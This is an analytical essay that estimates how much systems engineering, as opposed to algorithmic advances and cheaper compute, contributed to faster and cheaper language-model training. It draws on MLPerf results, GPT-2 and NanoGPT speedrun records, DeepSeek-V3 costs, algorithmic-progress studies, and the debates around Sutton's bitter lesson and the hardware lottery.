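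A large speedup may have nothing to do with systems engineering, even on identical hardware. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), which collects statements by participating companies, HPE reports cutting the time for the Llama 3.1 405B benchmark on one rack of NVIDIA GB300 chips from 475 minutes to 158. It did this by shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises. A smaller batch reduced the time to 50 minutes. Both changes were to learning settings, and HPE submitted the results in a division with looser rules.

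Chip makers' headline comparisons often change the hardware along with the number format and software. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that 512 chips finished the Llama 3.1 405B benchmark in 64.6 minutes using 4-bit numbers, 1.9 times as fast as 512 chips using FP8 one round earlier. The faster run used GB300 chips, and the slower one used GB200s. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page says that the GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale in the June 2026 round. If the new chip gave the same 1.6-fold speedup here, the 4-bit format and better software together contributed only a further factor of about 1.2.

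NVIDIA also lists what individual software changes contributed to its DeepSeek-V3 result in the June round:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Running the whole step without waiting for the host processor, and fusing kernels | more than 8% |
| Faster router and token handling | 5% |
| Better overlap of expert traffic with computation | 8% |
| More even pipeline stages | 4% |

If these gains multiply, the combined speedup is about 1.27 times, not counting an 8-bit version of attention for which NVIDIA gives no figure. The first change alone made the smaller GPT-OSS-20B model 93% faster, so how much a technique helps depends heavily on the model.

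Outside MLPerf, NVIDIA claims a record speed for training DeepSeek-V3 of 1,648 trillion FLOP per second per chip on 256 GB300s. Its earlier result on the GB200 was 606 trillion. On the GB300, software improvements sped up Megatron Core, NVIDIA's own training software, by a factor of 1.5 in six months. Two other training frameworks, TorchTitan and JAX, were much slower at first. On the same hardware, TorchTitan became about 6 times as fast, and JAX became nearly 10 times as fast, reaching 1,025 trillion.

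By these figures, JAX began at roughly 100 trillion, about one-sixteenth of the record. The measurements are a vendor's own, and the gains of 6 and 10 times partly reflect how little anyone had tuned those frameworks for a new chip and a difficult model. Still, the results show how much performance a developer could lose by using general-purpose software before specialists had adapted it.

These tests provide little information about failures. CoreWeave trained the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark on 8,192 chips in 2.02 minutes, and a cluster of that size would have a failure about every six hours at Llama 3's failure rate. Quadrupling the number of chips made the job only 2.7 times as fast, so it used 46% more chip time, although CoreWeave describes its scaling as near-linear.

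### The falling cost of GPT-2

Cost figures for training the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, span a longer period. Karpathy estimates that it cost about $43,000 in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week at $8 an hour each. In 2024 he reproduced it with his program llm.c in 24 hours on a server with eight H100s. This cost $672, at the rate of $28 an hour given in Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy said that his newer program, nanochat, had trained a model in 3.04 hours, for about $73, that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests.

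The total reduction is about 600-fold, which Karpathy credits to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. The last part, from 24 hours to 3.04, was achieved on the same kind of server. But nanochat also uses a different optimizer, architecture and measure of success, so the eightfold speedup does not isolate the effect of systems engineering. RepoPilot, a site that summarizes code projects, lists a later record of 1.65 hours, reached partly by changing the dataset.

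Gundlach tried to estimate how much systems engineering contributed to the drop in training cost from 2019 to 2024. He divided the original cost of $50,000 by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 because llm.c needed fewer operations, then compared the result with the 2024 cost of $672. He reports a remaining factor of about 2.25, though the division gives about 2.5. He warns that some of his inputs could be off by a factor of four, so the systems contribution might be negligible or fairly large.

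His hardware figure also seems too high, because it uses NVIDIA's listed H100 rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second. The rate for ordinary matrices is 989 trillion. At that rate, operations became only about 5.5 times cheaper, which raises the factor left for engineering to around 4.5, or 3.9 if the original run cost $43,000.

Comparing utilization gives a similar answer. If GPT-2 trained on 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, the 6ND rule implies that training took 9 × 10^20 FLOP, about 11% of what the TPUs could have done in a week. The llm.c run used about 30 billion tokens and reached about 39% of the H100s' peak, 3.5 times GPT-2's utilization.

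Another estimate is far higher. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites Parker Whitfill's finding that GPT-2 training has become 707 times as fast on fixed hardware since 2019. It also reports that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 1.6–1.7 a year, or 27–41 over seven years. Dividing 707 by this reduction leaves a factor of about 17–26 from faster processing. Much of the disagreement is probably over which gains count as software. Whitfill's figure includes the switch to BF16, which can bring the matrix units of a fixed modern chip into use, so it counts their speed as a software gain. Gundlach's method assigns that speed to hardware.

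### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small GPT-2-sized language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, all using the same data and eight H100s. The organisers publish the code for nearly every record. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* page reproduces the log of records up to early 2025, by which time the training time had fallen from 45 to 2.93 minutes. The table groups the 20 improvements by their descriptions in the log and multiplies the speedups within each group.

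| Kind of change | Records | Combined speedup | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 6, 7, 10 | 1.3× | Dividing the optimizer's extra work among chips, a new version of PyTorch, BF16 activations |
| Learning algorithm | 2–4, 8, 9, 11, 13, 14, 17, 18, 21 | 4.2× | The Muon optimizer, a tuned learning rate, extra connections between layers |
| Both | 5, 12, 15, 16, 19, 20 | 2.8× | A new attention kernel with longer texts, an FP8 output layer with a new learning-rate schedule |

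Systems work thus accounts for a factor of between 1.3 and 3.7, depending on how much of the mixed group is credited to it. Some records arguably belong in a different group, but moving one or two would not change the order.

The token counts suggest an even smaller contribution. The baseline needed 10 billion tokens and the three-minute version 0.73 billion, a 14-fold reduction, while training time fell 15-fold, so the time per token barely changed. Gundlach estimated the number of operations for each record up to 2026 and likewise attributes a factor of only about 1.1 to anything other than a reduction in operations.

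However, this is a net figure. Muon needs fewer tokens but does more work at each update, and record 6 made the run 16% faster by dividing that work among the chips. Such a change offsets the time a better algorithm adds per token, so it hardly shows up in the overall time per token.

The baseline was also already fast. By the 6ND rule, llm.c's 45-minute run had a utilization of about 35%, so full utilization would have made it at most three times faster. The contest's rules exclude some of the remaining systems gains, including a compiler setting that saved about three seconds per run but took 25 minutes to prepare. The contest runs on a single server, which rarely fails and has no slow network to other servers, so it omits most of the problems of a large cluster.

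Engineering seems to have kept contributing a substantial share of the speed gains as the easier improvements ran out. A contributor's rough estimates in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* add up to 19 seconds saved by machine learning and 9 by engineering in mid-2025. The record was down to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds) by March 2026, according to METR, and to 77.3 seconds by June, according to Wang (2026).

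### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives the best-known figure for cheap frontier training, $5.576 million. This is 2.788 million H800 GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. It covers the final model's pre-training, its extension to longer texts and its post-training. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the trials of the FP8 recipe. Because the figure is based on a rental price, it does not show what it costs to buy and house a cluster.

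At the same $2 an hour, the run in the first row of the ladder would cost $59 million, or 10.6 times as much. But by the 6ND rule, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B took 11.5 times as many. The two runs therefore cost about the same per operation, even though DeepSeek used FP8 for much of the arithmetic. DeepSeek's chips had slower links than H100s, and its mixture-of-experts design needed more communication.

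DeepSeek's low cost therefore came mainly from needing fewer operations, while engineering kept the cost of each operation from rising.

The labour that such figures omit can cost far less than it saves. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) estimates that a further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 of human work. A speedrun record uses less than a dollar of chip time, but a 1% saving on an $89 million training run is worth $890,000. Finding and testing an improvement at that scale surely costs more, but it could cost 100 times as much and still save money in a single run.

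### A range for the systems factor

If we credit NVIDIA for its matrix units, three engineering factors remain in the ladder: 2 for using 16-bit numbers instead of TF32, 1.9 for utilization and 1.8 for running time. Their product is 6.9, or 3.4 if we also credit the number format to hardware. FP8, with measured gains of 22–34%, would raise the upper figure to about 9. A systems factor of roughly 3 to 10 therefore seems reasonable for a large run, compared with practice around 2020 on the same chips. The GPT-2 estimates of 2 to 4.5 fit the lower part of this range, since they come from a much smaller model and hardly involve failures.

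The estimate depends most on whether the matrix units count as engineering, which would raise the ladder's total to 50. The choice of comparison has the next largest effect. Even GPT-3's 21% took specialists who had split a model across many chips, and software as slow as the first JAX version on the GB300 would push the factor well above 10. The estimate also depends on cluster size. With 1,000 chips and a failure every two days, a developer could keep the run going most of the time with fairly simple tools, which would remove most of the factor of 1.8. The whole range assumes that the developer can split the model across chips at all.

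## What estimates of algorithmic progress count and leave out

Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how many fewer operations a newer model needs to reach a given level of performance. Most systems engineering leaves the number of operations unchanged, so the best-known estimate for language models, a factor of 22,000 in about a decade, does not make a systems factor of 3 to 10 negligible.

### Where the factor of 22,000 comes from

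Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. For each, they recorded the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, the publication date and how well the model predicted standard test texts. They then fitted a formula of this kind:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the publication date in years, and A, B, α and β describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The rates a and b measure progress. If b is positive, a newer model learns as much from D tokens as an older one would from a larger number. Since training takes about 6ND FLOP, the two rates add up to the growth rate of "effective compute".

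In the central fit, a is about 0.06 and b about 0.9, so each parameter became 6% more useful every year and each token 2.5 times as useful. Neither rate is statistically significant on its own, but the combined rate is. Effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and the ten best-fitting versions of the formula gave a median of 7.8 months. A doubling time of 8.4 months implies about 14.4 doublings between 2014 and 2023, or a factor of 22,000. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and found no gain as large as 10,000 times in their data.

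### What a count of operations misses

Ho and colleagues list FlashAttention and software frameworks among the sources of algorithmic progress, but their formula can hardly measure the effect of either. It has no terms for chips, hours or dollars, so it treats a month-long run and a year-long run identically if N, D, the date and the loss are the same. The table applies this reasoning to some of the engineering described earlier.

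| Change | Practical effect | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Raising utilization from 21% to 40% | The same run takes about half as long | None |
| Running 90% of the time instead of 50% | The same run takes 56% as long | None |
| Paged memory for serving | Two to four times the throughput | None |
| MXFP4 instead of FP8, with a fixed Hadamard transform | Training is 9–10% faster | Looks like a step backwards, because the model needs 8–9% more tokens |

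Work on stability is also hard to see, because a run that diverges and never produces a model does not enter the data.

The estimate may indirectly include some of the engineering that lets models handle longer texts, which make the next token easier to predict. By a rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer texts was 10–60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues did not control for text length, and they think models' ability to handle long texts has grown substantially since FlashAttention.

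These estimates count most of engineering's contribution as growth in compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that physical training compute has grown about a million-fold since 2014, or 20 doublings. Adding algorithmic progress brings the total to 34 doublings of effective compute. The million-fold growth combines more spending, better chips and better use of the chips. A systems factor of 3 to 10 would account for 1.6 to 3.3 of the 20 doublings. This is only a rough indication, because that factor compares current practice with practice around 2020, and a comparison with 2014 could give a larger factor.

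### How uncertain the rate is

These estimates depend heavily on the performance level researchers choose. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, a 2022 paper on image classifiers, reports that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and about every three weeks for 88%.

The formula also assumes that everyone who publishes at the same time has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes part of their advantage to the data, and the estimate of progress is too low. If better algorithms let them use less data, the estimate is too high. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation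 between algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Whitfill can't say which case applies, but one comparison suggests an overestimate. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04, so a first-pass correction would divide the yearly growth rate by nine. Taken literally, that would cut the total from 22,000 to about 3 (the ninth root of 22,000), which seems far too low given what direct experiments have since found. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference in β to the range of model sizes in their data.

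A newer paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), addresses part of the problem by comparing models that share a training recipe. It combines scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, uses three families of Llama models to estimate how capability rises with compute alone, and attributes the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Using only the Llama 3.1 family gives an estimate of 20-fold.

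An average for the whole field may also describe individual companies poorly. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note that a leading company may keep its innovations secret, or find ones that suit only its own combination of models, hardware and software. Engineering gains are often specific in this way, since a kernel tuned for one chip and one model may be of little use to other companies. An estimate that assumes all companies share these innovations would then overstate how fast outsiders progress.

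### Two ideas that explain most of the gain

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain. It measures each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. The experiments replaced one component at a time in a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older or alternative version.

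| Component | Newer version | Older or alternative version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | SwiGLU | GELU | 1.17× |
| Encoding of token positions | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Normalization | Before each sublayer | After each sublayer | 1.87× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine decay | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |

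Reverting the first four components together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted by multiplying their separately measured gains. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse in a modern network than it did alongside other components of its time, so testing components one at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent design that was standard in language modelling before 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times less. Even after including generous estimates from the literature for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers, the total gain stayed below 100 times.

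The advantage of the transformer grew, however, as the models got better. At a lower target loss, it was 29-fold instead of 7.9-fold. Above an unavoidable minimum, the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers, where C is the training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), which gives:

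advantage of the transformer ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. The modern and older transformers had almost the same exponent, so the smaller improvements seem to help about equally at every scale.

The other innovation that depends on scale is a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in compute to train a larger model. Under their rule, ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, the DeepMind paper that introduced the Chinchilla model found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. Following the older rule becomes more inefficient as compute grows.

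Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023:

| Innovation | Gain | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller components | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

Two ideas, each with a famous paper, account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, while a decade of smaller improvements contributed little. This is the strongest evidence for histories centred on named ideas.

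### How far the extrapolation reaches

The experiments used small transformers, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight NVIDIA V100 chips. By the 6ND rule, the largest run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 is an extrapolation to about 65,000 times more compute. Small errors in the exponents therefore have a large effect on the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they did not hold that loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The transformer and Chinchilla accounted for most of the gain throughout, so the ranking is much less sensitive to the exponents than the total is.

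The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. However, all the texts were only 128 tokens long, and transformers may have a larger advantage on long ones. The gain for mixture of experts is a rough value of 2 from the literature. The total excludes data and tokenizers because the estimates for them were too uncertain. It is also unclear how many developers followed the Kaplan rule.

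The comparison with the factor of 22,000 also mixes two different periods. Gundlach and colleagues apply that figure to 2012–2023 and find that their own total falls short of it by a factor of 6.5, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for the nine years 2014–2023. At the same yearly rate, eleven years would give a factor of about 200,000, and the unexplained factor would be nearer 60.

### Whether engineering caused the gains from scale

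One can argue that engineering deserves some credit for the large algorithmic gains, because they appear only with large amounts of compute, which engineering helped make affordable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress totals only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. They also say that measuring progress in FLOP leaves out FlashAttention, methods for splitting models across chips, and much of the value of stable training.

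The reply has some force, but the gain of 3,360 required only some fairly limited engineering, because the compute level in the calculation is modest by current standards. It is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/24 of the compute used to train GPT-3. A single server with eight H100s could perform that many operations in about seven weeks at 40% utilization. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute suits a model with about 10 billion parameters, which needs about 170 GB of memory for training. A developer would have to split the model across at least three H100s, but would not need a huge cluster or elaborate recovery from failures.

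Engineering was indispensable for the largest models, which do not fit on a few chips. If the transformer's advantage kept growing at the same rate up to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B, it would be about 22 times larger than in the largest experiment. This estimate is very speculative because Llama 3.1 405B used nearly 200 million times as much compute as that experiment.

Engineering was necessary for the gains from scale, but so were money, chips and data, so necessity alone does not show that engineering was the larger cause. A better test is to estimate how much would be lost without it. At the upper end of the systems factor, a developer without the engineering would have a tenth of the useful compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would also shrink by a factor of 2.4, making the total loss a factor of 24, measured by the compute an LSTM would need. Replacing the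 transformer with an LSTM, without changing the budget, would lose a factor of several hundred.

Engineering therefore contributed more than its direct saving suggests, but less than the transformer on this measure. The calculation assumes that worse engineering would have made the run smaller. When it would have prevented the run entirely, as at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a factor of 10 is too low.

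### The transformer as a design for parallel chips

The transformer is partly a way to use hardware more efficiently. A recurrent network such as an LSTM reads a text in order, and its internal state at each token depends on its state at the previous one. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, argues that this prevents a chip from processing many tokens of a text at once. Developers can process several texts in parallel instead, but memory limits how many, especially when the texts are long.

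With a batch of 16 texts, the recurrent part of an LSTM uses each weight it reads for only 16 tokens at a time, about 5% of the roughly 300 needed to keep an H100 busy. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text together because they are known in advance, and a mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. If each of the 16 texts has 8,192 tokens, the transformer uses each weight it reads for 131,072 tokens at a time.

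A transformer can do more operations on a long text than a recurrent network and still finish sooner, because it processes the text in parallel. A recurrent network's computation grows only in proportion to text length, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reports a record in translation quality after twelve hours of training on eight NVIDIA P100 chips, or 96 chip-hours. *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) credits the transformer's parallelism with making it feasible to train much larger models.

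The transformer is still an algorithm, because it changes what the computer calculates. But its designers chose it partly for engineering reasons, and FLOP counts leave out that part of its value. Hypothetically, if transformers ran at five times the utilization of LSTMs, their advantage in chip time would be five times the advantage that Gundlach and colleagues report. Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 7.2 times, but similarly say this could be too low if the design also made it easier to use more compute.

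Counting this benefit would credit more progress to the transformer itself, rather than to later engineering. It would also weaken the contrast between ideas and infrastructure, since the transformer succeeded partly because it suited the chips. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that this advantage is limited to training, because a transformer still generates text one token at a time.

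### Why shares of credit do not add up

Suppose engineering and algorithms each make training 10 times as efficient, for a total factor of 100. Removing either one would reduce the factor to 10, a loss of 90%. Each therefore seems responsible for 90% of the result, and the two shares add up to 180%.

Taking logarithms avoids this by turning multiplication into addition, and it gives each factor half the credit. The Shapley value, another method, averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. It also gives each factor half here, but the two methods give different shares when the factors are unequal. The table uses the upper value of 10 for the systems factor and 3,360 for the algorithmic gain, and it leaves out money and hardware.

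| Method | Engineering, 10× | Algorithms, 3,360× |
|---|---|---|
| Share lost if removed | 90% | 99.97% |
| Shapley value | 45% | 55% |
| Logarithms | 22% | 78% |

The Shapley value for engineering is high because a factor of 10 adds 9 units when applied first but 30,240 when applied last. All three percentages are correct. Ho and colleagues' results vary for similar reasons. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied about 42% of the growth in effective compute, but a Shapley analysis of prediction error put their share at 5% to 40%, depending on the models compared.

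Even logarithms fail when one factor changes the size of another, as compute does with the transformer's advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Doubling A leaves it unchanged, while doubling T quadruples it. If A is 10 and T is 100, doubling either one doubles capability. The contribution of better algorithms therefore depends on how much compute was available when they were introduced.

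The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. There is no fixed baseline for measuring engineering progress either.

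## Whether the bitter lesson understates engineering

A well-known explanation of AI progress gives most of the credit to growing computation, rather than to named ideas or engineering. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a subject, by a large margin. Other researchers have used his essay to justify training ever larger language models. If he is right, systems engineering might seem like a detail, or even the kind of human cleverness he warns against.

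### Four contests between knowledge and computation

Sutton's evidence comes from four fields:

| Field | Methods built on human knowledge | Methods that beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs based on how people understand the game | Massive, deep search, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Knowledge of the game's special features, meant to reduce searching | Search combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
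| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s on, then deep learning |
| Computer vision | Hand-designed detectors for edges, shapes and other features | Neural networks that build in only convolution and a few invariances |

He argues that researchers tend to assume a fixed amount of computing power, which makes adding human knowledge the easiest way to get better results. Doing so helps at once, but the gains level off. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project takes, researchers have far more of it than they planned for. Search and learning are the two kinds of method that can keep using the extra computation.

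Sutton grants that knowledge and computation don't have to conflict. But he thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one isn't spent on the other, and built-in knowledge complicates a method and makes it harder to scale.

### The work behind available computation

Sutton attributes the bitter lesson to the falling cost of computation and writes that more computation "inevitably becomes available". Critics can object that much of this computation became available and useful only because people worked to make it so.

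Under the usual form of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, which is a 32-fold increase over ten years. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown a million-fold since 2014. Transistor counts are only a rough guide to the cost of an operation, but the comparison leaves a factor of around 30,000 to be explained by larger budgets, specialised chips and better use of the chips.

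Chip designers could not rely on smaller transistors either. In *Cloud TPU*, a chip conference talk from the same year as Sutton's essay, the Google engineers Chao and Saeta (2019) said that many devices were no longer scaling well and that the remaining gains would come from designing chips for specific applications. Sara Hooker (2020) wrote in *The Hardware Lottery* that with the end of Moore's law, hardware would have to "earn" any further increase in compute.

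People then had to work out how to use the chips for training. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to classify cats with a 2013 project that did the same task with two CPU cores and four graphics chips (GPUs). Manufacturers had developed GPUs for video games and film animation, and researchers had to find ways to divide a neural network among them. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post by someone who trains models, similarly argues that scaling looks almost trivial from outside but depends on a huge number of details, though it acknowledges that it relies largely on impressions from practice.

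On this view, human ingenuity moved to a different part of the work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this argument in *A Better Lesson*, a week after Sutton's essay appeared. He pointed out that people design the network and the training procedure, and encode what a system should learn in its training labels. Even the convolutional networks in Sutton's vision example contain a human insight, that an object can appear anywhere in an image. Brooks considered it "sleight of hand" to call this success without human input. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including ingenuity and energy.

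Brooks also mentioned special-purpose chips, which depend on people finding shortcuts that don't change the results. He meant chips for running trained networks, but his argument extends easily to kernels and distributed training. His prediction that every new machine learning problem would need new hardware has held up less well. Meta, for example, has trained both recommendation models and language models on the same chip, AMD's MI350X.

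### Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the machine

Sutton's defenders can reply that he objects only to building knowledge of the task into a system. An attention kernel contains nothing about grammar or chess, and a scheme for splitting a model across chips would work as well on any other data. Sutton says that the winning chess program used "special hardware and software", and he doesn't treat this as an exception to the lesson. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, describes the lesson as finding techniques that use compute most effectively and scalably. By that description, Sutton is recommending systems engineering.

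Unlike task knowledge, engineering can also become more important as computation grows. Chip failures are more frequent on a larger cluster, so recovering from them matters more, whereas a chess program's rules of thumb matter less once it can search more deeply. Engineering can also serve many tasks, while knowledge of chess openings is useless in Go. Brooks is right that people still have to supply ingenuity, but he overlooks how much more the same ingenuity may achieve when applied to engineering rather than task knowledge.

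It is not always clear whether a built-in assumption counts as general or as human knowledge. Convolution is useful because of a fact about images, yet Sutton accepts it. If every assumption that succeeds counts as general and every one that fails counts as human knowledge, the lesson can't be wrong. Kernels and parallelism are easier to classify because they barely change what the model computes.

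This reply shows that engineering is consistent with the lesson, but it narrows what the lesson claims. Sutton writes that leveraging computation is the only thing that matters in the long run. If leveraging includes years of work on number formats, kernels and failure recovery, the statement is much more plausible, but it no longer implies that progress follows from cheaper chips alone. In his account of speech recognition, computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". Sutton doesn't discuss how hard it was to find that means, which is what the objection is about.

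### How tools decide which ideas scale

Hooker's essay uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. This raises a further difficulty, because how well a method scales then depends partly on what hardware and software exist. The transformer, for example, scales well partly because it suits parallel chips.

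Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including a way to train convolutional networks. But the CPUs of the time were poor at multiplying matrices, because all their data had to pass through a single channel to memory. The programming languages LISP and Prolog suited symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules, but good software for neural networks became common only in the 2000s.

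Sutton attributes researchers' reliance on human knowledge partly to psychology, but some of them may have chosen the methods that worked on the computers they had.

Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and says that it pays off only if customers need it for more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrate on operations sure to stay in demand, such as matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that this could lock the field into transformers and lead it to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion.

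### Capsule networks and the missing kernel

*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), by Google researchers Barham and Isard, argues that software can have the same effect. Systems researchers keep speeding up a few large, inflexible kernels for established models, which makes new kinds of model harder to explore. Barham and Isard encountered this problem while working on capsule networks, a design for image recognition.

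An ordinary neuron outputs one number. A capsule outputs a vector, whose length represents the probability that some object or part is present and whose direction represents properties such as position and size. Each capsule i sends a "vote" to each capsule j in the next layer:

vote_ij = W_ij u_i

output_j = squash(Σ c_ij × vote_ij)

Here u_i is the lower capsule's vector, W_ij is a learned matrix for that pair of capsules, and squash shortens the result to a length below 1. The network recomputes the weights c_ij for every image. Over several rounds, it gives more weight to votes that agree with the output of the capsule receiving them.

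This is awkward for an AI chip. If 16 capsules feed 16 others and each vector has eight numbers, a layer has 256 separate 8-by-8 matrices, where an ordinary layer might have one large matrix. The layers also had to repeat the votes across positions in the image, and no standard kernel did this. Barham and Isard could run them reasonably well on CPUs but had only two unattractive options on GPUs and Google's TPUs:

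- **Generate a new kernel automatically.** The compilers of the time could handle only small pieces of code, often slowly. Even for an ordinary convolution, one was still a factor of eight short of good performance after an hour's search.
- **Rearrange the data to fit existing kernels.** This was easier and faster, but it moved about 100 times as much data as necessary.

An operation that does 300 FLOP per byte of data moved can keep an H100 busy. If it had to move 100 times as much data, it would do only 3 FLOP per byte, and the chip would run at about 1% of its peak. Barham and Isard call this kind of drop a performance cliff.

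Slow software was probably not the main reason capsule networks failed. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, used automatically generated kernels to make training 2.2 times as fast. But Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 versions and found serious faults in the design. In a typical five-layer network, capsules in the second and third layers sent their output to fewer than two of the 16 capsules in the next layer on average, almost regardless of the image. Fewer than half the capsules in the third and fourth layers were active, because the gradients that should have trained the others had vanished.

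Mitterreiter and colleagues also report that the best capsule model reached only 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, while the best conventional networks exceeded 90%. Capsule networks therefore illustrate how missing kernels can hinder research, but they are weak evidence that a superior idea lost to an inferior one. Hooker leaves open whether capsules were the future of computer vision and acknowledges how hard it is to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

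Mixture of experts is a more encouraging case. Its uneven workloads also fitted standard kernels badly, but engineers wrote new ones. Manufacturers can adapt hardware too, as NVIDIA did when it made exponentials faster on the B300 to suit an established method. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence chip design by writing software for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which gives manufacturers a market. A poor fit may therefore only delay an idea with wealthy backers, but ideas without them could disappear before anyone learns whether they were good.

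### Sutton and Hooker on language models

Sutton does not regard large language models as a clear success for his bitter lesson. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people have written. Rogers (2026) calls this a "human knowledge loophole". Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, and he would count that as another instance of the lesson. In a 2026 lecture reported by The Tech (2026), he said that developers can build in domain knowledge, but an agent also has to become more complex on its own while running.

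His complaint is about data, so it doesn't count against systems engineering. Yet the hardware lottery could work against his alternative. Serving many users at once is cheap because they share each read of the model's weights. If each user's copy kept learning, the copies would have different weights, and the chips would have to read each set separately. Developers might avoid this by having one model learn from everybody, or by limiting individual changes to a few weights. Until they do, models that stay fixed after training are cheaper to serve, regardless of which approach learns better.

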